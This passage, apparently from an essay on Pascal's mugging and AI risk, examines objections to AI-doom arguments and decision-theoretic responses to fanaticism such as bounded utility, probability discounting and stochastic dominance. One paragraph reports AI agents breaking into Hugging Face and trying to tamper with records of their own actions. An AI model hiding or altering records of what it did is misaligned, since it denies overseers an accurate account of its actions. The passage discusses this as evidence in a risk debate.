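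Failed predictions still give us a reason to start out sceptical. Suppose 100 people have predicted the end of the world and all were wrong. A rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next prediction a 1/102 chance of being right, or about 1%. If we then find evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the probability rises to about 9%. Without such evidence it stays at about 1%, which is 100,000 times Price's limit.

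Failed predictions of disaster count more against a new prediction when they rest on the same reasoning. If someone has repeatedly used one theory of AI to predict a disaster by a certain date, each failure should lower our confidence in that theory. A failed prophecy based on scripture is much weaker evidence against the theory.

### Human failings

Some critics argue that AI is dangerous only because of human failings. Kaplan writes that if somebody tells an AI to wipe out humanity and gives it the means to do so, "that's on us". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a fuller version of the argument:

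1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness or malice.
2. So we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. We already have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

Nuclear weapons also threaten humanity only through human failings, because people have to build them and then launch or mishandle them. We have good reasons apart from nuclear war to want careful officers and peaceful governments. But it would be absurd to conclude that we have little need to study nuclear war or put locks on warheads. Some of the most useful precautions are designed on the assumption that people will continue to be careless or malicious.

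A defender could say that AI differs from a warhead because it might act without anyone's order. But that would make it more dangerous than a warhead, and it contradicts the premise that AI threatens us only through human failings, unless building such a system is itself a failing. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar reply for a case where several groups of researchers each act reasonably, but their discoveries are dangerous in combination. If the defender calls their lack of coordination a human failing too, then every harm from technology comes from human failings, and the first premise doesn't help us decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most for AI, we would have to study the same scenarios we would neglect if we accepted the argument.

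Kaplan supports his view with the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. He notes that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and asked for advanced hacking, and that the agents then finished their task and reported the results instead of pursuing goals of their own. This is some evidence that they were not seeking power for themselves. But the agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions, which is hard to describe as waiting for instructions. And even if a person is to blame for what an AI does, that does not make a disaster less likely.

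The argument does show that measures aimed at people can reduce the danger from AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this an important truth, and Kaplan himself wants regulators to test and approve the more powerful systems. The argument also shows that nobody has to build a dangerous superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one." But people could also have chosen not to build nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them.

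### Replacing "destroy" with "save"

Kaplan also offers a quick answer to arguments that AI will destroy humanity. He replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and finds the result much more plausible. For instance, an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, and AI might help people deflect asteroids or prevent famines.

A parallel argument works only if the evidence supports both versions equally well. It does if the original argument is only that AI will probably destroy humanity because it will be powerful enough to do so. That power is an equally good reason to expect AI to save humanity, so on its own it supports neither conclusion.

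Grace's three-step argument is different, because one of its premises is that AI systems' goals will probably be bad for humans. If we change "bad" to "good", Grace's reasons no longer support the premise, since neither the difficulty of specifying goals nor competition for resources is a reason to expect good goals. Someone who expects good goals needs other evidence, such as the good behaviour of current models.

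Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, makes an objection similar to the one about rival gods. He calls the case for AI doom speculation, and says that equally plausible stories point the other way. Perhaps AI will bring about utopia and we should build it as soon as possible. But in a finite calculation, opposite possibilities cancel only if their probabilities and values balance. Pursuing the good outcome also need not conflict with preventing the bad one. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of saving humanity and a 10% chance of destroying it. We would still want to reduce the 10% if we could do so without losing much of the 60%, just as we would want to make a drug safer if it cured 60% of patients and killed 10%.

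The substitution is a useful reminder to count the benefits of AI, including its help against other threats. But the size of each threat matters. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Removing that danger completely would not make up for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI itself would kill everyone. Pandemics may be a larger threat, so better vaccines developed with AI could count for much more.

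Kaplan's strongest example is road safety. More than a million people die in road accidents each year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to cut that number by 80% to 90%. This is a good reason not to ban AI in general. But self-driving cars already exist without superintelligence, so the example counts against a ban on superintelligence only if, as Kaplan argues, regulators could not enforce one without stopping useful AI as well.

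## Why tiny chances of enormous value are hard to reject

Fanaticism is the view that for every finite good *x* and every probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that a chance *p* of getting *y*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *x* for certain. On this view, Pascal could have been right to hand the mugger his wallet.

We fix *x* and *p* first, then look for a *y* that is large enough. A fanatic therefore doesn't have to accept every stranger's offer, or think that one reward justifies a gamble at any odds. If *x* is saving one life and *p* is one in a million, the gamble has the higher expected value only when *y* is more than a million lives. Rejecting fanaticism means claiming that for some sure good and some small chance, no finite reward would be large enough.

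Negative fanaticism is the matching view about harms. It holds that we should accept any finite loss for certain to avoid any nonzero chance of a larger finite loss, as long as the larger loss is bad enough.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making a vast number of blissful lives possible in the far future. If enough lives are at stake, the research has the higher expected value even when its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Most people find it hard to believe that the research is the better choice, and many would blame the rule of maximising expected value. But the main arguments for fanaticism do not assume that rule.

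### Thirteen thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on.

| Trades | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
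|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10^2,302 | 10% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | Just under one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth of its value. Yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The general proof doesn't depend on multiplying by ten:

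1. Start with any good, such as one happy year for certain.
2. At each trade, multiply the probability by 0.999 and raise the reward as far as necessary to make the new ticket better than the old one.
3. After 13,809 trades, the probability is below one in a million. With enough trades it falls below any positive number.
4. "Better than" is transitive, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
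5. So the last ticket is better than the sure good.

The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. We can avoid it only by rejecting the second step or the fourth. Everyone must therefore accept at least one of these:

- **Fanaticism:** the last gamble is better than the sure good.
- **Timidity:** at some trade, no increase in the reward, however large, would make up for the tiny cut in its probability.
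- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

The trade that a timid person refuses could come anywhere in the sequence, even where the probability falls from 50.04% to 49.99%, so timidity is not the same as a sensible dislike of long shots. If the devil made each cut in probability a thousand times smaller, a timid person would still have to refuse one of the trades.

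Beckstead and Thomas add a case that makes refusing look worse. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We can redesign it to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is plainly an improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who thinks that saving any number of lives with a 9.9% chance is no better than saving 1,000 with a 10% chance must say that at least one of the redesigns was not an improvement.

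Someone who gives up transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the original year to the last ticket. But the devil could charge this person a penny for each trade and another penny to return the original ticket, then repeat the process. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it fair to take that option more seriously after seeing the alternatives.

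### Larger stakes and distant lives

Wilkinson's next argument relies on scale independence, the principle that multiplying every payoff in both options by the same positive number never changes which is better. If we think saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, it would be odd to reverse that judgement when the choice is between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 2,000. The principle fails for money, because a person's first thousand dollars are worth more to them than their hundredth thousand. Wilkinson applies it only to moral value, and assumes that each additional life counts as much as the last.

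Now suppose that fanaticism is false because no reward at odds of one in a million is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Scale independence then implies that no reward at those odds is better than saving even one life for certain. If one were, we could multiply the value of both options by 1,000, and the enlarged gamble would be better than saving 1,000 lives, which contradicts what we supposed.

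The alternative is that no reward at those odds is better than even a trivial sure good, such as sparing someone a moment's itch. Then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no reward at the lower one is better than any benefit at the higher one. If they were a trillionth of a percentage point apart, the lower chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives would be no better than the higher chance of relieving the itch. Wilkinson finds this at least as absurd as giving up scale independence, and thinks fanaticism is more plausible than either.

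Another group of arguments concerns lives we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two projects. With made-up numbers, the large project has a 50% chance of creating *N* happy lives, and the small project has a 0.05% chance of creating 1,000. Whatever we do, there is also a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy lives, and it contains them in exactly the cases where the large project would succeed.

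| Total happy lives | 50% | 0.05% | 49.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| If we do neither project | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| If we choose the large project | 1,000 + *N* | 0 | 0 |
| If we choose the small project | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The large project should be better, since it has a far higher chance of creating far more lives if *N* is a trillion. But in total lives, the choice is between a 50% chance of an enormous number and a 50.05% chance of 1,000. This is the same kind of choice as one of the devil's trades. Someone who refuses that trade must deny that the large project is better, so their beliefs about the galaxy have changed what they should do here.

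Wilkinson applies the same idea to history. Suppose we avoid fanaticism by giving a world with *n* good lives a value of *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which never reaches 1. We can add 100 good lives for certain, or take a 10% chance of adding 5,000. If nobody else has ever lived, the sure option is better, with an expected value of 0.091 against 0.083. But if 10,000 people had good lives in ancient Egypt, the gamble is better, with 0.912 against 0.910. We would therefore need to know how many good lives there were in the distant past before deciding whom to help today.

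Some ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid this result, because adding a fixed number of past lives never changes their rankings. Wilkinson has another objection to these views, which Jeffrey Russell sets out in detail in a 2021 draft of *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Archaeologists know little about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If our uncertainty about those lives has a suitable pattern, adding them to both a long shot and a safe option makes the long shot dominate, so the long shot is better. Yet these views imply that if archaeologists found out how well those people lived, the long shot would not be better, whatever the finding. It seems irrational to judge an option better when we already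 know that we would withdraw the judgement after learning more.

### The St Petersburg game

Fanaticism has absurd results of its own. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes one flip, the game saves two lives. If it takes two flips, it saves four lives, and each further flip doubles the number. The expected number of lives saved is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

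The sum grows without limit, so if we value each life equally and maximise expected value, the game is better than saving any finite number of lives. But every possible result of the game saves only a finite number of lives, so the game is better than any result it could produce.

Suppose we have two separate St Petersburg games, A and B, and B turns out to save 1,024 lives. We would rather play A than save those lives, and the same would be true of any other result of B. If A is better than every possible result of B, it seems A must be better than B, but by the same reasoning B must be better than A.

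Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face this problem even if they do not maximise expected value. For any good, fanaticism guarantees a reward so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than that good. It also guarantees a larger reward such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first reward for certain, and so on forever. A game that offers all these rewards with those probabilities is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of the second reward alone, so it is better than the first reward for certain. The same reasoning applies to every later reward, so the game is better than each of its own possible results. To avoid the contradiction, a fanatic has to give up at least one very plausible principle about comparing gambles with their results.

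In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that people whose preferences give rise to the St Petersburg paradox have a problem even if there is nothing wrong with infinite value as such. These people cannot give the St Petersburg game any value that an outcome could have. They also violate an extension of the sure-thing principle to infinitely many cases. The principle says roughly that if one option is at least as good as another in every possible case, it is at least as good overall.

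Fanaticism also leads to Pascal's original wager. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than some sure good, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and can use their resources either to build a utopia or to look for a way to achieve infinite value. Fanatics would probably keep searching even as they grew more certain of failure, and never build the utopia.

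### When the principles contradict each other

The argument about the distant galaxy depends on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. The published version of *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell, 2023) shows that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

The proof uses three lotteries. *W* is the St Petersburg game with happy lives as the prize. *X* and *Y* also depend on an extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, *X* gives one life and *Y* gives one less than twice the result of *W*. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap places. These are the results when the extra coin lands heads:

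| Happy lives | *W* ends on flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| *X* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Y* | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| *X* and *Y* together | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two copies of *W* | 4 | 8 | 16 |

*X* and *Y* each have a 1/2 chance of giving one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. *W* offers one more life at each of those probabilities, so by stochastic dominance it is better than either. Separability then implies that *W* here and a copy of *W* in a distant galaxy are together better than *X* here and *Y* there, even though the two pairs always produce the same total number of lives.

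Separability therefore proves too much in the most serious way, because together with stochastic dominance it leads to a contradiction. One way out is to apply separability only to gambles with finitely many possible results. Russell shows that this restricted principle is consistent with dominance and still supports fanaticism. But the reason for believing in separability was that events we can't affect should not influence our choices. That reason applies equally to gambles with infinitely many results, so the restriction needs its own justification.

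The argument about the Indus Valley has a similar fault. It assumes that if an option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Suppose there are two separate St Petersburg games, and the first yields one more life than the second for any given number of flips. By stochastic dominance, the first game is better. But whatever result we learned for the first game, it would be a finite number of lives, and the second game, still unplayed, would be better. So a fanatic has to reject the assumption that Wilkinson uses to defend fanaticism. Russell's draft proves in general that the assumption and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism.

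A weaker assumption, which covers only finitely many things we might learn, does not rule out fanaticism. Together with dominance, a few other principles, and the principle that a fixed number of past lives makes no difference, it implies that either fanaticism or negative fanaticism is true. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true, and writes that all the consistent views "are very strange". In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptology argument against Russell's objections, and holds that its premises can be justified.

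### A view that requires neither preference

We can reject fanaticism without claiming that people must always refuse long shots. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses "anti-fanaticism" for the stronger claim that rationality requires us to prefer some sure good to a small enough chance of anything better.

Tarsney points out that few real choices are between a sure thing and a long shot. Voting might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 50.0001%, while staying at home allows an hour of television whoever wins. To cover such choices, anti-fanatics must hold more generally that some improvement, such as an extra happy year, is always preferable to a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

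This rule makes their preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the small amount of probability is one third. That is much too large to be realistic, but it keeps the example short. Each ticket below pays a number of happy years that depends on which of three equally likely balls comes out of a bag:

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
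| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Moving from A to B takes away four years if the ball is red, and then adds a year whatever the colour. Under the rule, the extra year is worth more than a one-third probability of those four years, so an anti-fanatic must prefer B to A. For the same reason, they must prefer C to B and D to C. But A gives four years for certain and D gives only three, so anyone should prefer A to D.

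If the amount of probability were one in a million, the circle would take a million trades and still leave the anti-fanatic a year worse off. In his proof, Tarsney assumes only that for every outcome there is a better possible one, that we should prefer the better of two certain outcomes, and that our preferences should not form a circle. He admits that a very long circle would be harder to exploit, but still considers it a serious problem.

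He recommends the permissive view that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. A person may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot without regarding them as equally good. To avoid ending up worse off, the person treats each choice as settling their preference between the options. Someone who has traded A for B and B for C now ranks C at least as high as A. Since A is better than D, they will refuse to trade C for D.

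The permissive view avoids the circle but not the trilemma. If the last of the devil's tickets is not better than the original year, and "better than" is transitive, then at least one trade is not an improvement, however large the reward. Beckstead and Thomas define timidity broadly enough to include this case. The permissive view adds that a person may accept or refuse that trade. Tarsney does not claim to have answered the arguments for fanaticism, so the view mainly helps people who already find fanaticism hard to believe.

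### Whether leading to fanaticism refutes an argument

Critics often reject an argument about superintelligence because it leads to fanaticism, the view that any certain good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a good enough outcome. The argument does lead to fanaticism if it tells us to maximise expected value and puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Pascal's wager uses the same premises, so the comparison with it is fair. But critics also need to be confident that fanaticism is false, and denying it means accepting one of two other strange views. One is timidity, the view that it is sometimes right to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slightly lower chance of success. The other is non-transitivity, the view that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Gaunilo did not face this problem when he objected that Anselm's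 proof of God would also prove the existence of a perfect island, because he could deny that the island existed without accepting anything strange.

Suppose someone who has never seen the trilemma has a credence of 5% in fanaticism, 10% in timidity and 5% in non-transitivity. The proof shows that at least one of the three is true, so these credences are too low. If she treats them as mutually exclusive and raises her credences in proportion, they become 25%, 50% and 25%. She still thinks fanaticism is probably false, but she can no longer dismiss it as absurd when an argument leads to it.

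Wilkinson would lower her confidence further, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism must be wrong. It less clearly favours fanaticism over timidity, since nobody has a reliable sense of how much better 10^694 happy years are than 10^693.

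"It leads to fanaticism" is therefore a fair reply to someone who presents maximising expected value as obviously correct, but it does not answer someone who has considered the alternatives and finds fanaticism the least bad. To answer that person, the critic has to say which of the devil's trades to refuse, or why "better than" is not transitive, and then defend the consequences.

Thinking that fanaticism is probably false may not be enough to avoid acting on it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and handles this by maximising expected utility, as she would with any other uncertainty. Given a plausible further assumption, her overall utility function must be a weighted sum:

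*u* = *a* × *u*₁ + *b* × *u*₂

Here *u*₁ is the utility function of a timid theory, *u*₂ is that of a fanatical one, and *a* and *b* are positive weights. Since *u*₂ has no upper limit, neither does *u*, however small *b* is. She must therefore prefer a tiny chance of a large enough good to any sure good, even if she is almost certain that fanaticism is false. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way. She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most credible. With the credences above, that would be a timid one, and she would turn down the long shot.

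## Bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities

People who reject fanaticism still need a way to choose between a certain good and a small chance of a much larger one. They could put a ceiling on utility, ignore very small probabilities, or give up maximising and only rule out choices that are clearly worse. If they adopt one of these rules to escape a Pascal's mugging, they also have to accept what it implies in other cases.

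### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is a measure of value for decisions that can approach but never pass a fixed ceiling. A simple example is

*u*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *K*)

where *x* is the number of lives saved and *K* is 10 billion. Saving *K* lives has a utility of 1/2, and no number of lives has a utility of 1.

Saving a million lives for certain has a utility of about 0.0001. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving lives always has an expected utility below 0.00001, so even if it could save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, saving the million for certain has about ten times the expected utility. The St Petersburg game is also no longer better than every result it could produce, because its expected utility is about the same as that of saving 33 lives for certain.

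Bounding utility leads to timidity when a lot is already at stake. Suppose the same agent can save 10¹⁴ lives for certain, which has a utility of about 0.9999. A bigger rescue with a one-in-5,000 risk of saving nobody would have an expected utility of at most 0.9998, so the agent would refuse it no matter how many more lives it might save.

The agent is also extremely cautious at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this problem with a coin toss. Suppose we will save 10¹⁴ lives if a coin lands heads and one million if it lands tails. The agent would rather raise the tails result to three million than raise the heads result to any number, however large.

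### Choosing *K* and deciding whose lives count

The choice of *K* needs a reason, because it determines which gambles the agent accepts:

| *K* | Chance below which no prize beats a sure million lives | Largest risk worth taking to improve on 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10¹² | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion | 99 in 100 |

A larger *K* makes the agent less timid but more willing to take long shots. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen notes that a very high ceiling can still lead to choices that seem fanatical, and that the standard axioms for expected utility typically require utility to be bounded. The axioms are a reason to have some ceiling, but not to put it in any particular place. Ten billion is close to the number of people now alive, but it is hard to see why that should affect how much an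 extra life is worth. And someone who chose *K* because it gives the right answer about muggers can't then use the function as evidence that paying muggers is wrong.

A lower limit on how bad things can get is even harder to justify. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, each additional year of a bad life seems no less bad than the one before.

The agent's choices also depend on whose lives *x* includes. Suppose it includes every good life so far, and there have been 110 billion of them. Saving a million more people for certain then adds about 0.00000069 to utility, while a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a trillion adds about 0.00000074. The gamble is now better, although saving the million was much better when *x* counted only the lives we save. Wilkinson's example about ancient Egypt raised the same problem, and good lives in distant galaxies would cause it too.

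We could avoid this by counting only the lives each decision saves, but then the total utility would depend on how we divided up our decisions. Two separate rescues of 10 billion people would have a utility of 1/2 each, while a single rescue of all 20 billion would have a utility of 2/3.

An agent with bounded utility may even seek out long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out that an earlier generation faked the records of a happy past. Suppose the records show 10¹⁴ good lives, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are fake and hardly anyone lived well. If the records are genuine, utility is already so close to its upper bound that extra lives add almost nothing. The agent would therefore prefer a project that saves 20,000 people only if the records are fake to one that saves a million only if they are genuine.

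### Treating small probabilities as zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, responds to the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging by arguing instead that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces this approach, called small-probability discounting, to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to solve the St Petersburg paradox.

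The philosopher Nicholas Smith has a more permissive version. As Tarsney describes it, we may ignore probabilities that are "rationally negligible". Both paying the mugger and refusing can then be reasonable, whereas Monton considers paying a mistake.

Both versions need a threshold, such as one in a billion, but no number is an obvious choice. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists this as the first of four objections to the approach. It also distinguishes two kinds of small probability. A lottery ticket may have a known one-in-a-billion chance of winning, whereas a one-in-a-billion credence that a mugger has magic powers reflects our uncertainty about what the world is like. Someone could ignore the second kind and still take the first seriously.

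A more basic problem is that the rule depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose a medicine has a 50% chance of saving a patient, who could then live any of 10 billion slightly different lives, all equally likely. The medicine is well worth taking if we count survival as one outcome. But if we count each possible life as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 20 billion, so we would ignore them all and judge the medicine worthless. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) raises the same objection to ignoring improbable states of the world, and adds that people who do so cannot respond to differences among the states they ignore.

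Small risks can also add up. Suppose a developer's AI agents carry out a billion tasks a year, and each task has a one-in-10-billion chance of causing a disaster. Each risk is below the threshold, but the risk for the whole year is nearly 10%. The developer should consider the tasks together. But then we need a principle for deciding which choices to group, or a mugger could ask us to group his offer with every similar offer that anyone will ever receive.

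Ignoring small probabilities can lead us to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose one plan saves ten people, and another saves some number between 11 and two billion, with every number equally likely. Each result of the second plan has a probability of about one in two billion. If we ignore them all, the second plan appears to save nobody, and we choose the first.

### Repairing the rule

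Kosonen, who has looked for the most plausible way to discount small probabilities, describes the simplest one. We assume that very improbable outcomes will not happen, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then maximise expected utility. This doesn't help with the two rescue plans, because it excludes every outcome of the second, leaving no probabilities to rescale.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. We rank each option's outcomes from worst to best, set aside the worst billionth and the best billionth of the probability, and compare the averages of what remains. We use the discarded outcomes only to break ties. The second rescue plan then loses a few of its most extreme outcomes but still saves about a billion people on average, so we choose it. How finely we divide outcomes also no longer matters, because similar lives stay next to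 each other in the ranking.

Tail discounting has strange consequences near the threshold. If the threshold is one in a billion, a 0.99-in-a-billion chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives counts for less than a 1.01-in-a-billion chance of saving one. Just above the threshold, the rule is still fanatical, because a 1.01-in-a-billion chance of saving enough people outweighs any certain good.

People who ignore small probabilities can also disagree with their later selves. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that we will have to choose between saving one person for certain and a one-in-10-million chance of saving 10²⁰ people. Today, the long shot has an overall probability of one in 10 billion, which we ignore, so we want our later selves to save the one person. But if the choice arrives, the probability will be one in 10 million, large enough that we don't ignore it, and we will take the long shot.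 We would therefore pay now to commit ourselves to saving the one person, a choice we could make later for free. Kosonen counts vulnerability to such "money pumps" among the serious problems with the alternatives to fanaticism.

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise rule for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to choices much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

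Kosonen also describes a version with no threshold, in which we first rule out whatever we know to be false and then maximise expected utility. Someone who knows that the mugger has no magic powers can ignore him. The same rule would rarely justify ignoring AI safety work, since hardly anyone could claim to know that it will fail.

### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney proposes that we may choose any option unless another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other option gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some levels. This rule sets no ceiling on utility and no threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

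This seems far too weak. Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of causing one death. The gamble is better on average, but neither option dominates, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss and the gamble might save two people.

The result can change if we care about the total number of good lives in the world and are uncertain how many there are already. Consider our chance of reaching a total of at least 1,000:

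| Lives already in the world | Do nothing | Gamble succeeds (+2) | Gamble fails (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 998 | Falls short | Reaches 1,000 | Falls short |
| 999 | Falls short | Reaches 1,000 | Falls short |
| 1,000 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1,000 | Falls short |
| 1,001 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1,000 |

The gamble helps in two rows if it succeeds and hurts in one row if it fails. Success and failure are equally likely, so if each row has a probability of one in 10,000, the gamble raises our chance of reaching 1,000 by one in 20,000. The same is true of every other total if neighbouring totals are about equally likely. The gamble then dominates doing nothing, so we must take it.

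Tarsney shows that this works in general. If one option has a higher expected value than another, it will dominate once our background uncertainty is wide enough, as long as very high and very low totals do not become improbable too quickly. In one illustration, we are 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of zero. We can do nothing or take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving people:

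| People saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules almost agree about the modest prize, but for the larger one, there is a wide range of probabilities at which we may decline the gamble even though it has the higher expected value.

The gap exists because a long shot can raise our chance of reaching any given total by at most its own chance of success. Suppose we can instead save one person for certain. This brings us up to the total whenever the background falls exactly one life short of it. If the background is spread fairly evenly over a billion lives, the chance of that is about one in a billion. A long shot with a much smaller chance of success therefore cannot dominate, even if it might save 10⁵² lives, so we may take it but don't have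 to.

Where the line falls depends on how uncertain we are. Tarsney considers a billion lives a conservative figure, since nobody knows how many other beings the universe contains, and its size has no known upper limit. If our uncertainty covered 10²⁰ lives, even a chance of about one in 10²⁰ could make a long shot compulsory. Tarsney would treat that as a discovery about what we should do, not as an objection to the rule.

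The rule has its own drawbacks. What we must do here depends on how much we know about distant beings, much as it does for a bounded agent who counts every life. If we knew the background exactly, the rule would permit us to choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. The case for such wide uncertainty is clearest for people who give some weight to the total amount of good in the world, although Tarsney thinks it plausibly extends to someone who cares only about their own welfare.

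An agent with the utility function above would also have to respect stochastic dominance, because its utility always rises with the number of lives. If it counted every life in the universe and was uncertain enough about how many there were, it would have to take many of the gambles that the ceiling on its utility was supposed to rule out.

### Small changes to a substantial risk

AI safety work usually slightly reduces a risk that may already be substantial, rather than offering a tiny chance of survival in a world that is otherwise doomed. Some remedies fail in such cases. Tail discounting, for example, ignores only the most extreme billionth of probability at either end. If the risk of extinction is 10%, extinction and survival both remain in the calculation, so reducing the risk by one part in 10²⁰ still counts in full.

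Bounded utility can fail too. Suppose humanity will almost certainly go on to have 10⁵⁰ good lives, but has a one-in-10²⁰ chance of ending with only 8 billion. With *K* at 10 billion, removing that risk is about 18,000 times as good as adding a million lives for certain, because in nearly every case the million lives would be added to a world whose utility is already almost at its upper bound.

*Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a forum post, describes two proposals by Tarsney for people who want to resist these long shots too. One is compact expected utility, in which outcomes can reach the maximum utility. A large enough sure improvement then raises every outcome to that maximum, so no long shot can do better. The drawback is that either some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it, or we must sometimes be indifferent between a better outcome and a worse one even when both are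 certain.

Quantile discounting compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst results to their best. If one option is better almost everywhere and worse only over a range narrower than some threshold, we choose it, however much worse it is within that range. Saving someone for certain improves the result at nearly every percentile, so it beats a small enough reduction in the risk of extinction. Tarsney considers this rule the most plausible way to resist such long shots in general, but remains sceptical of it because it leads to the circular preferences that he uses as an argument against anti-fanaticism.

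### What changes for AI safety work

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and someone can either save ten people for certain or do safety work that reduces the risk. In the first column below, the work reduces it by one in a million and 8 billion lives are at stake. In the second, it reduces it by one in 10²⁰ and 10⁵⁰ lives are at stake, as in Bostrom's calculation. Both thresholds are one in a billion, the background uncertainty covers a billion lives, and the ceilings apply only to the lives at stake. Where quantile discounting gives no answer, the table uses expected value.

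| Rule | Ordinary case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Safety work | Safety work |
| Bounded utility, *K* = 10 billion | Safety work | Ten people |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Safety work | Ten people |
| Tail discounting | Safety work | Safety work |
| Stochastic dominance | Safety work | Either |
| Compact utility, maximum at 10 billion lives | Safety work | Ten people |
| Quantile discounting | Safety work | Ten people |

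None of the remedies changes the verdict in the ordinary case, but most change it in the extreme one. With a higher threshold of one in 100,000, simple discounting and quantile discounting would favour saving the ten people even in the ordinary case. But if 10,000 researchers all made that choice, they would save 100,000 people and give up 80 million expected lives. A funder deciding whether to pay for all 10,000 would choose the safety work under every rule in the table, because the researchers' combined effect of one percentage point is far above either threshold.

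## Simulation arguments

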